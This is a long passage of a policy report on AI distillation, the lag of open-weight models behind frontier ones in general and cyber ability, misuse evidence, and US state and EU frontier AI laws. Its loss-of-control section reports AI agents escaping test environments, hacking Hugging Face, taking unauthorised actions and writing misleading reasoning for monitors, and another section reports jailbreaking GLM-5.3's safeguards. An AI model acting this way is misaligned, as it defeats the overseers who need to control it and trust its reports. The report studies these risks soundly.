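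Anthropic calls this early evidence, and the company can count only the distillers it detects. The data they still collect may also be enough to matter. If a company was collecting 100 billion tokens, a 90 percent cut would leave 10 billion, more than twice what it takes to distil R1. A 99 percent cut would leave 1 billion. The two kinds of data may not be equally useful, but the difference between 90 and 99 percent could decide whether the defence works.

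The three agencies also advised developers to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, which could make the data less useful without alerting the distillers. But many ordinary businesses also send thousands of similar requests, so a developer could mistake an honest customer for a distiller and secretly give it worse answers.

Governments had taken few formal measures by mid-October. Zhou writes that the United States had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to them, and had no comprehensive policy on distillation. It relied more on companies' technical defences and on bans on government purchases of Chinese models.

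None of these measures can recall a student model once it has been trained. Anthropic warns that distilled models rarely have safeguards as strong as the teacher's. It also says that Zhipu distilled skills in cyber operations from leading American models. What people can do with such a model once its weights are public is a separate problem from how its developer obtained those skills.

### If the leaders stop sharing their best models

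Fine-tuning and distillation both require someone else to build a strong model and publish its weights or let people use it. An owner that only sells access can later withdraw it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced it would stop supplying the editor with models in November. It then extended the deadline, and on December 2 the companies agreed to continue. The new agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's outputs, so American developers evidently worry about how other American developers use their outputs too.

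Moonshot couldn't have withdrawn Kimi K2.5 in that way, but a developer of open-weight models can keep its next model closed. Epoch AI reports that Meta and Alibaba have both switched back and forth between open and closed releases.

Epoch AI also points out that the leaders could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected customers. If this became normal, followers could distil only the weaker models on sale. They would still learn something from the hidden models, because leaders often make their cheaper products by distilling their own best models.

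The earlier formula for a follower's wait gives a rough idea of how much a complete loss would matter. If distillation saves a factor s in compute, and the requirement falls by a factor g each year, a follower with constant compute that lost access to it would arrive later by:

delay = ln s / ln g

With a fourfold saving, the delay is about 15 months if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, and 7 months if it falls tenfold. If the follower's compute also grows 4.1-fold a year, the delay shrinks to 4 to 7 months. Secrecy would therefore give governments some extra time to prepare, but it wouldn't permanently stop a determined and well-funded follower from catching up.

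The effect on fine-tuning is harder to predict. If the developers of the best open-weight models depend on distillation as much as the American agencies believe, closing off the leaders' models would slow those developers too, and a company like Cursor would have to start from a weaker base. If those developers rely mostly on their own research, little would change. Anthropic's new defences may help to settle this. If they work and other leaders adopt similar ones, Chinese models should start to fall further behind within a year or so, unless distillation mattered less than the agencies say.

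Leading developers earn their income by selling access to their models, so they would lose money by keeping them internal. The public would also lose information, because outsiders learn a good deal about a model by using it. A government that counted on secrecy to slow the followers would need another way to find out what the leaders had built.

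## How far behind the followers are, and whether danger begins at the frontier

The best open-weight model is the best model a small team can run without anyone's permission. Most estimates from 2026 put it two to seven months behind the best publicly available closed model. Small teams that train their own models are usually further behind, but a team that only wants to use the capability doesn't have to train anything.

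### Measuring the lag in general ability

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in the simplest way, using an Artificial Analysis index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days back to when a closed model on public sale first scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

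These lags grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Raschka's figures for earlier releases, such as 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, are also for the day of release, when the lag is smallest.

The lag also depends on which release one counts from. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights a few weeks later, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. Measured from the launch, Moonshot as a developer was between one and two months behind Anthropic.

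A lag measured in days doesn't reflect how far the leader has since advanced. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368, well above K3.1 Pro, but its release didn't lengthen Moonshot's lag because Fable 5.1 had already reached 337. A big jump by a leader lengthens the measured lag only later, if followers are slow to match it.

For Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026) instead calculated an average lag in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best closed model wasn't significantly better. Scores on Epoch's capabilities index are uncertain, so they recalculated the index many times on resampled data and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

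That rule favors the followers. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the lag rises from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). But its uncertainty range of 148 to 159 included the score of GPT-5.5, which was released three days later.

The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. That gain took OpenAI eight and a half months, which is another reason to think four months is at the low end.

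Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, fitted trends to METR's results and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind. Since it also found that closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, the lag implies that their horizons were longer by a factor of:

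2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Mozilla puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind would have a horizon of about seven hours.

Open models' horizons were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. The gap is 0.8 of a doubling, so if both trends continued, open models would catch up in:

0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

This extrapolation doesn't deserve much trust. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and a follower that advances by copying the leader has less to copy as it gets closer.

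The averages also hide large differences between skills. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 came first in blind votes on code for websites, ahead of every closed model. On professional knowledge work, it trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 percent of the time. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

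### Measuring the lag in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the dangerous skill with the best measurements. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 also got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, in a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

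AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has few such simulations. A model can also stall in a long attack either because it doesn't know how to do the next step or because it loses track of its plan.

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also tested GLM-5.2. On cyber tasks, CAISI found the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Overall, it found the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about four months in cybersecurity and six months overall.

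Epoch AI, by contrast, estimates a longer lag on cyber than on general ability. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that the successor model, GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Epoch's estimate for general ability is four months, although the two estimates cover different periods.

Whether GLM-5.3 is behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Zhipu's own account, GLM-5.3 beat both on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. It came behind both on ExploitBench, which also tests whether a model can develop a working attack.

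In its December follow-up, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network.

| Measure | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the day its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3 | 93 days |
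| Raschka, general index | Amazon Ergo, December 3 | 177 days |
| Edwards and Emberson, general index | Best open model each day, January to May | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Mozilla, length of task | Trend for open models | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, all skills tested | GLM-5.2, June | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, June | About 4 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, June | 4 to 7 months |
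| Lee and Barry, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, October | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | About 5 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the spread in estimated lags comes from timing and from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up, and more comes from the tests used. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers concentrate more on the public tests. Lags measured on public tests are therefore too short.

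The amount of computation allowed in a test may have a similar effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget on several benchmarks. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets and solved harder tasks, so tests with small budgets can understate frontier capability. The main experiment covered only OpenAI and Anthropic models, so it doesn't show that open-weight models gain less from a larger budget. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, GLM-5.2 still matched the same closed models.

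Cloutier and colleagues think a single set of benchmarks should not be used for the whole period, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a leading company moves ahead with a new method, then others work out what it did and catch up. By their measure, open models have matched the first closed model of each new era in half the time it took in the era before.

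That pattern rests on only two halvings across three eras. By contrast, Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. AISI found that the cyber lag shrank after 2025 and then stayed about the same. Overall there is no clear trend, though a lag of well over a year would now be surprising.

### The models that only their developers can use

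All of these estimates start from the day a closed model becomes publicly available. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models that are "far more powerful" than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

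The full lag is the measured lag plus the time the leader had the capability before releasing it. That time is roughly known in one case. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it 117 days later, so a lag measured from the release date misses nearly four months.

Developers don't release every model, so the followers' lag can't always be counted from a release date. In August, Anthropic described an internal system called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic described the improvement as noticeable but smaller than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

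Nobody outside these companies can say how much longer the true lag is. Mills relies on more than two dozen sources who gave no test scores, and followers may have unreleased models too. Moonshot had K3.1 Pro for weeks before publishing its weights, and Zhipu at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Still, if the leaders' hidden models are as strong as Mills's sources believe, the followers lag by more than any figure in the table. That gives governments more time to prepare, if the companies tell them what they have built.

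### Harms that need only a fixed level of ability

A model months behind the frontier is capable enough to cause some harms. When the makers of an open-source program fix a security flaw, they often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. An attacker can study the fix to learn what the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

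Firefox's developers had already found and fixed the flaws, so giving them a better model wouldn't have solved this problem. Users would have been safer only if the updates had reached them sooner.

GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic staff, found that both models could build complete attacks on their own. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 working exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Withholding Mythos Preview had given defenders about five months to prepare.

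An attacker may also prefer a weaker model if it is cheap. In AISI's July tests, one run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### Whether safeguards survive

Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques didn't work on the protected Claude models they tested. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Zhipu, which makes GLM, so this comparison needs independent support.

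CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. AISI encountered a few refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro but easily got around them. However, CAISI thought GLM-5.2 might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

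Stricter training by Zhipu would have a limited effect, because refusal training is one of the few safeguards left once the weights are public, and AISI notes that people can often remove it easily. A capability that is fairly safe behind a company's own service can therefore be much more dangerous a few months later, when an open-weight model matches it.

### Evidence of actual attacks

By October 6, more than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco takes this from Nathan Lambert, who saw it as a weakness in the case for banning open models. It is some evidence that attackers were slow to use the model, or that something other than a lack of AI capability had been holding them back.

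But the absence of attributed attacks is weaker evidence that a model isn't being misused when its weights are open. OpenAI and Anthropic can find misuse in their own records, while someone running GLM-5.3 on rented chips leaves no record with Zhipu. This is much of what worries Saxe in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that most criminal hacking isn't held up by a single difficult task, and that a model criminals can run privately could transform it by being fairly good at many tasks.

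According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This suggests that the attackers used an open-weight model but doesn't prove it, because open-source agent software can also run on closed models.

A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures came later in October and included flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, calls this the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. His best guess is that people were working much harder to repair the internet, and he takes reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the PHP flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google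 models. At least that part of the scare therefore began with defenders using the leading companies' models.

### Biological misuse

The evidence on biology is thinner, and the most direct test found little danger from mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

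This is better evidence than a written test, because a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may not be able to help a beginner do it. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leaders on biology tasks doesn't show that the model could help a beginner in practice.

However, a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect. If it had two equal groups and half of the people without AI succeeded, AI would have had to raise the success rate above 70 percent for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the benefit. The participants were also all novices, and trained biologists may gain more.

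The result also dated quickly. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. The open-weight Kimi K2.5, released that January, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of mid-2025. The trial therefore gives some reassurance about the open-weight models available when it was published, but much less about K3.1 Pro or the latest closed models. Open-weight models lag by about half a year, so if a trial takes that long to run and publish, governments won't see the results before open-weight models catch up with the ones it tested.

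### Loss of control

Other dangers should appear first at the frontier. If a system is more capable than any before it, its developer may not know how it will behave or whether existing controls will work on it. A small team using a model six months behind the frontier is working with abilities that others have already seen.

The known incidents mostly fit this. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems during testing and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta also reported that models they were testing had escaped their closed environments. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, most by Mythos 5.

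Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. A regulator that examined only public models would learn of such a problem months late, if at all. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This kind of danger is a strong reason to watch the few companies that build the most capable systems.

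Two things slightly weaken the case that danger begins at the frontier. The leading companies and AISI look harder for such behaviour than most small developers can, so it may also occur elsewhere unnoticed. Cursor's fine-tuned coding model, whose training run was far from the largest, showed a mild form of it when it recovered deleted code it was supposed to rewrite.

The danger also spreads beyond the frontier. If a leading developer finds that its models become hard to control at some level of ability, an open-weight model may reach that level within a year. By then people should know about the problem, and perhaps how to deal with it. But thousands of users could be running the open-weight model, and many would lack the leading developer's monitoring and staff.

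### Dangers that depend on who has the better model

In cybersecurity, the outcome often depends on how an attacker's model compares with a defender's. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. It planned to limit the model's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first and release the rest of Astra broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a policy can preserve a defender's advantage even when followers are close behind, because defenders keep getting newer models.

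In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had become so good that limiting access to the leading developers' models no longer made much difference. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren took this as a sign that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities from malicious users.

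Uren is mostly right about harms that need a fixed level of skill, though restriction still delayed them by some months. He is less convincing about harms that depend on relative strength, because a defender who has exclusive use of a better model for five months can repair a lot if repairs are quick enough. But the advantage protects only those who have access to the better model and the staff to use it, so a hospital with old software gains little from a model available to Microsoft.

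AISI's tests can't show how large the defender's advantage is. In July its simulated networks had no active defenders, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms, so the scores show what an attacker's model can do when nobody resists. The three newer networks had stronger defences, and K3.1 Pro still did about as well as Mythos 5, but that result compares two attackers, not an attacker with a defender.

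### A frontier result without training a model

A small team can also get frontier results by paying to use a leader's model. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. It was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard, and had survived two years of expert review.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. A key that would have taken 2^128 steps to break, for example, would now take about 2^64, roughly 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so the attack did no harm.

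The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $225 million at the prices used earlier, more than 2,000 times as much. One person with access to the right model could therefore do work at the frontier of cryptography without training anything, and a regulator looking for large training runs would not notice them.

But Anthropic could have ended the researcher's access at any time, which nobody could do with an open-weight model that had the same ability. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits about five months later, but cryptographic research is a different skill, and it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 could have found the attack on HAWK.

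## Whom the present laws cover

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that use training compute to decide which developers of advanced AI have special duties. The three states use the same threshold, 10^26 FLOP, and reserve most of the duties for companies with large revenues. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and applies regardless of revenue, so a developer with no duties in the three states can still have substantial ones in Europe.

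### What each law requires

The American laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) came first. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) then rewrote New York's RAISE Act to match it, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in July 2026. The EU's rules are part of its AI Act, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies them. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

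| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None |
| Main safety duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework | Evaluate the model, then assess and reduce its risks |
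| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Required for serious incidents |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | No, but the Commission can evaluate models |
| Compute from fine-tuning | Added to the original run | Added to the original run | Added to the original run | Added to the original run, with a separate test for other companies' modifications |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
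| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |

In the three states, anyone who trains a general-purpose model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer". It must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects unreleased weights. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments it makes of the risks from using its models internally, so these laws also cover models that a company never releases.

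A frontier developer with less revenue has much lighter duties. When it releases a model, it has to publish a short report that includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but the report doesn't have to mention any dangers.

All frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a rival stole a model and quietly used it, the developer wouldn't have to tell any of the three states, even though the theft could immediately end the developer's lead.

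Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor can see unredacted documents and checks whether the company has complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, but doesn't have to test the models.

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass this threshold, which may be before training starts. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By November, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

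Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 comply with the EU's rules. The Commission treats a developer's later work on the same pretrained model as part of the original, so a company that keeps improving a model it first sold in July 2025 seems to have until August 2027 for the improved versions too.

### Registration instead of a licence

None of these laws requires a developer to get a licence before it trains or releases a frontier model. The New York and Illinois laws come closest. From January 2027, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of oversight.

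This is registration rather than licensing. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and neither law provides for officials to reject the statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on compute.

The EU doesn't require approval in advance either, but the Commission can demand that a provider reduce a model's risks or withdraw it from the market. In the United States, the Trump administration's control over some releases is still the nearest thing to a licence.

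Congress could replace the state laws, including SB 53, with a federal one. The Great American AI Act is still a draft, so it doesn't bind anyone.

### Composer 2 under the American and European rules

Composer 2, which Cursor made by fine-tuning Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, falls between the American and European thresholds. The base model's compute comes from the active parameters and training tokens of Kimi K2, from which K2.5 developed:

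6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Cursor has said that the base accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's compute, so the total is:

3 × 10^24 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Cursor's own share was about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Commission's guidelines give the same formula, but for models that use all their parameters for every token. Mistakenly applying it to all 1.04 trillion of Kimi's parameters would give nearly 10^26 FLOP for the base model alone and almost 4 × 10^26 for Composer 2.

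The American definitions count compute from both the original training run and fine-tuning, but Composer 2 reaches only about 12 percent of their threshold and Composer 2.5 about 20 percent. These figures are probably too low, because K2.5 took more compute than K2. Even if the extra training doubled the base's compute, the totals would be 24 and 40 percent. Cursor therefore has no duties under the state laws for either model.

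California's vetoed SB 1047 wouldn't have covered them either. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the bill's separate test for fine-tuned models, which required the developer to start from a model the bill already covered and add at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. Kimi K2.5 was probably too small to qualify as the starting model, and by these estimates Cursor added less compute than that for both versions of Composer.

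The result is different in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor used three times the original compute for Composer 2, nine times the threshold, so it would normally count as the provider of a new model. This conclusion is fairly secure because it depends only on the shares that Cursor published, not on the estimate for Kimi.

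Composer 2's total training compute is also about a fifth above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the EU would presume that it poses systemic risk. That margin is smaller than the 30 percent error that the guidelines allow in developers' estimates. But the estimate for its base model is a minimum, and Composer 2.5 is at about twice the threshold.

Cursor could argue that Composer isn't a general-purpose model, since the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. Sanger's remark that Composer 2 won't help with taxes would support this, although writing software covers many tasks. Cursor could also argue that Composer is less capable than the most advanced models. Cursor would have to prove this to the Commission, and its duties would continue while the Commission decided.

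### Six developers compared

The table shows how the rules apply to six kinds of developer, assuming that the American laws are fully in effect and that each developer's model is available in the EU.

| Developer | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A leading American lab | All the duties, but mainly for its models above 10^26 FLOP | All the duties for its models above 10^25 FLOP |
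| A well-funded start-up above 10^26 FLOP with little revenue | A basic report on each release, and incident reports | The same duties as the leading lab |
| A Chinese open-weight lab | None below 10^26 FLOP; above it, the start-up's duties until its revenue passes $500 million | All the duties above 10^25 FLOP, and lighter ones below |
| A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model (Cursor, with Composer 2) | None | Probably all the duties, unless Composer is too specialised |
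| A team that distils a closed model | None, unless its own model passes 10^26 FLOP | Usually light duties or none, because the teacher's training doesn't count |
| One person modifying a downloaded model | Almost certainly none | Normally none if the change takes less than a third of the original compute |

Even Anthropic, the leading lab, may have few duties under the state laws for many of its models. The company says most of its frontier models took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If so, the laws don't require safety reports when it releases them. Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted the duties to apply to the whole firm, but the states attached most of them to individual models.

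### Gaps that depend on size

The start-up in the table is small only in revenue, since a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $225 million at the prices used earlier. A company with nothing on sale, like Safe Superintelligence, could train such a model without publishing a framework or hiring an auditor. It also wouldn't have to publish the basic report until it made the model available to others.

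A small frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents, but the states have little power to punish it for failing to do so, because the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. An attorney general would have to use another law to fine a start-up for hiding an incident.

The revenue test also applies with a delay. A company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 wouldn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Its models could be in wide use for most of a year before it had to publish a safety framework.

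Most small teams have no duties because they train with much less than 10^26 FLOP. California's legislators chose this deliberately, writing in SB 53's findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to make its first recommendations by January 2027. It directs the department to keep the definitions aimed at the frontier and at well-resourced developers. If the department does so as models grow, it is more likely to recommend raising the threshold than lowering it.

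### Gaps that depend on location

None of the three state laws exempts foreign developers. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which could include an open-weight Chinese model running on a computer in Manhattan. But the model's training compute would have to exceed 10^26 FLOP, and nobody has established how much Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 used. Zhipu and MiniMax each had far less than $500 million in revenue in 2025, so neither could count as a large frontier developer in 2026.

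The EU's rules apply to any provider that makes a model available in Europe, wherever the provider is based. Uploading the weights to a public site counts as making a model available. A provider that releases a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP under a genuinely open licence doesn't have to write technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. These exemptions don't apply to models above that threshold.

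A developer can avoid the rules by clearly excluding the EU when it distributes its model. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties. The Commission then at least has a European seller to deal with, but a small software company may be responsible for a model that it didn't train and can't fully explain.

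Enforcement is harder when nobody sells the model. The Commission can fine a Chinese lab but may struggle to collect if the lab has no business in Europe. It can also demand a recall, but that wouldn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model private doesn't always put it beyond the EU's rules. The guidelines include models that a company uses internally if they are essential to a product or service it provides to others or affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that an American lab used only for its own research would probably fall outside the EU's rules, but the state laws could still cover it.

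### Gaps for distilled and modified models

New York's original bill, as published by the State Senate, would have covered some distilled models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million, or one produced by distilling such a model. The amended law has no clause on distillation.

The distillation clause disappeared when New York replaced the whole definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Legislators then adopted a text based on California's, which had never covered distillation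 separately. The switch to California's text most likely explains why the clause disappeared, since Hochul's quoted objection was general and the new law's findings don't mention distillation.

The old clause on distilled models would have been difficult to apply. Training a model on R1's outputs can cost less than $2,000, so a model distilled from a large enough one could have counted as a frontier model after a tiny training run. One version of the bill limited the clause to distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but that would have left out the cheapest ones. In any case, the bill aimed its duties at large developers, so it might have done little about small teams.

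The EU's guidelines explicitly leave out the compute that went into training a teacher model. They do count the computing needed to generate the teacher's answers, unless the answers are publicly available. This makes little difference. Suppose a team buys 100 billion tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, producing the answers takes:

2 × 100 billion × 100 billion = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

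That is a five-hundredth of the EU threshold. If training the teacher took 10^26 FLOP, none of that compute would count.

The rule for modified models has a similar weakness. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. They can therefore use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, worth about $75 million, to modify a model trained with 10^26 FLOP without becoming a provider. The Commission reasons that the same amount of extra training takes more compute on a larger model, but the rule also means that someone who starts with a larger model can usually spend more on changing it without taking on any duties.

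If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines instead set a fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (about $7.5 million of compute) for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (about $75,000) for other models. A person modifying a downloaded model at home is unlikely to spend even the smaller amount.

Compute is a particularly poor measure of changes to a model's safeguards, because removing them can take very little of it. Under the guidelines, however, the one-third test is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could decide that removing the safeguards meets that standard even if it took less compute than the test specifies, but it would first have to find out who removed them.

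The American laws are less clear about someone who slightly modifies a frontier model. Their definition of a frontier model counts the compute used in the original training run, so a modified copy of a model above 10^26 FLOP is probably still a frontier model. But a frontier developer seems to be someone who used that much compute to train the model, which this person hasn't done. If a court decided that such people were frontier developers, thousands of hobbyists could have to publish reports, which legislators surely didn't intend.

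### When a threshold covers too many models

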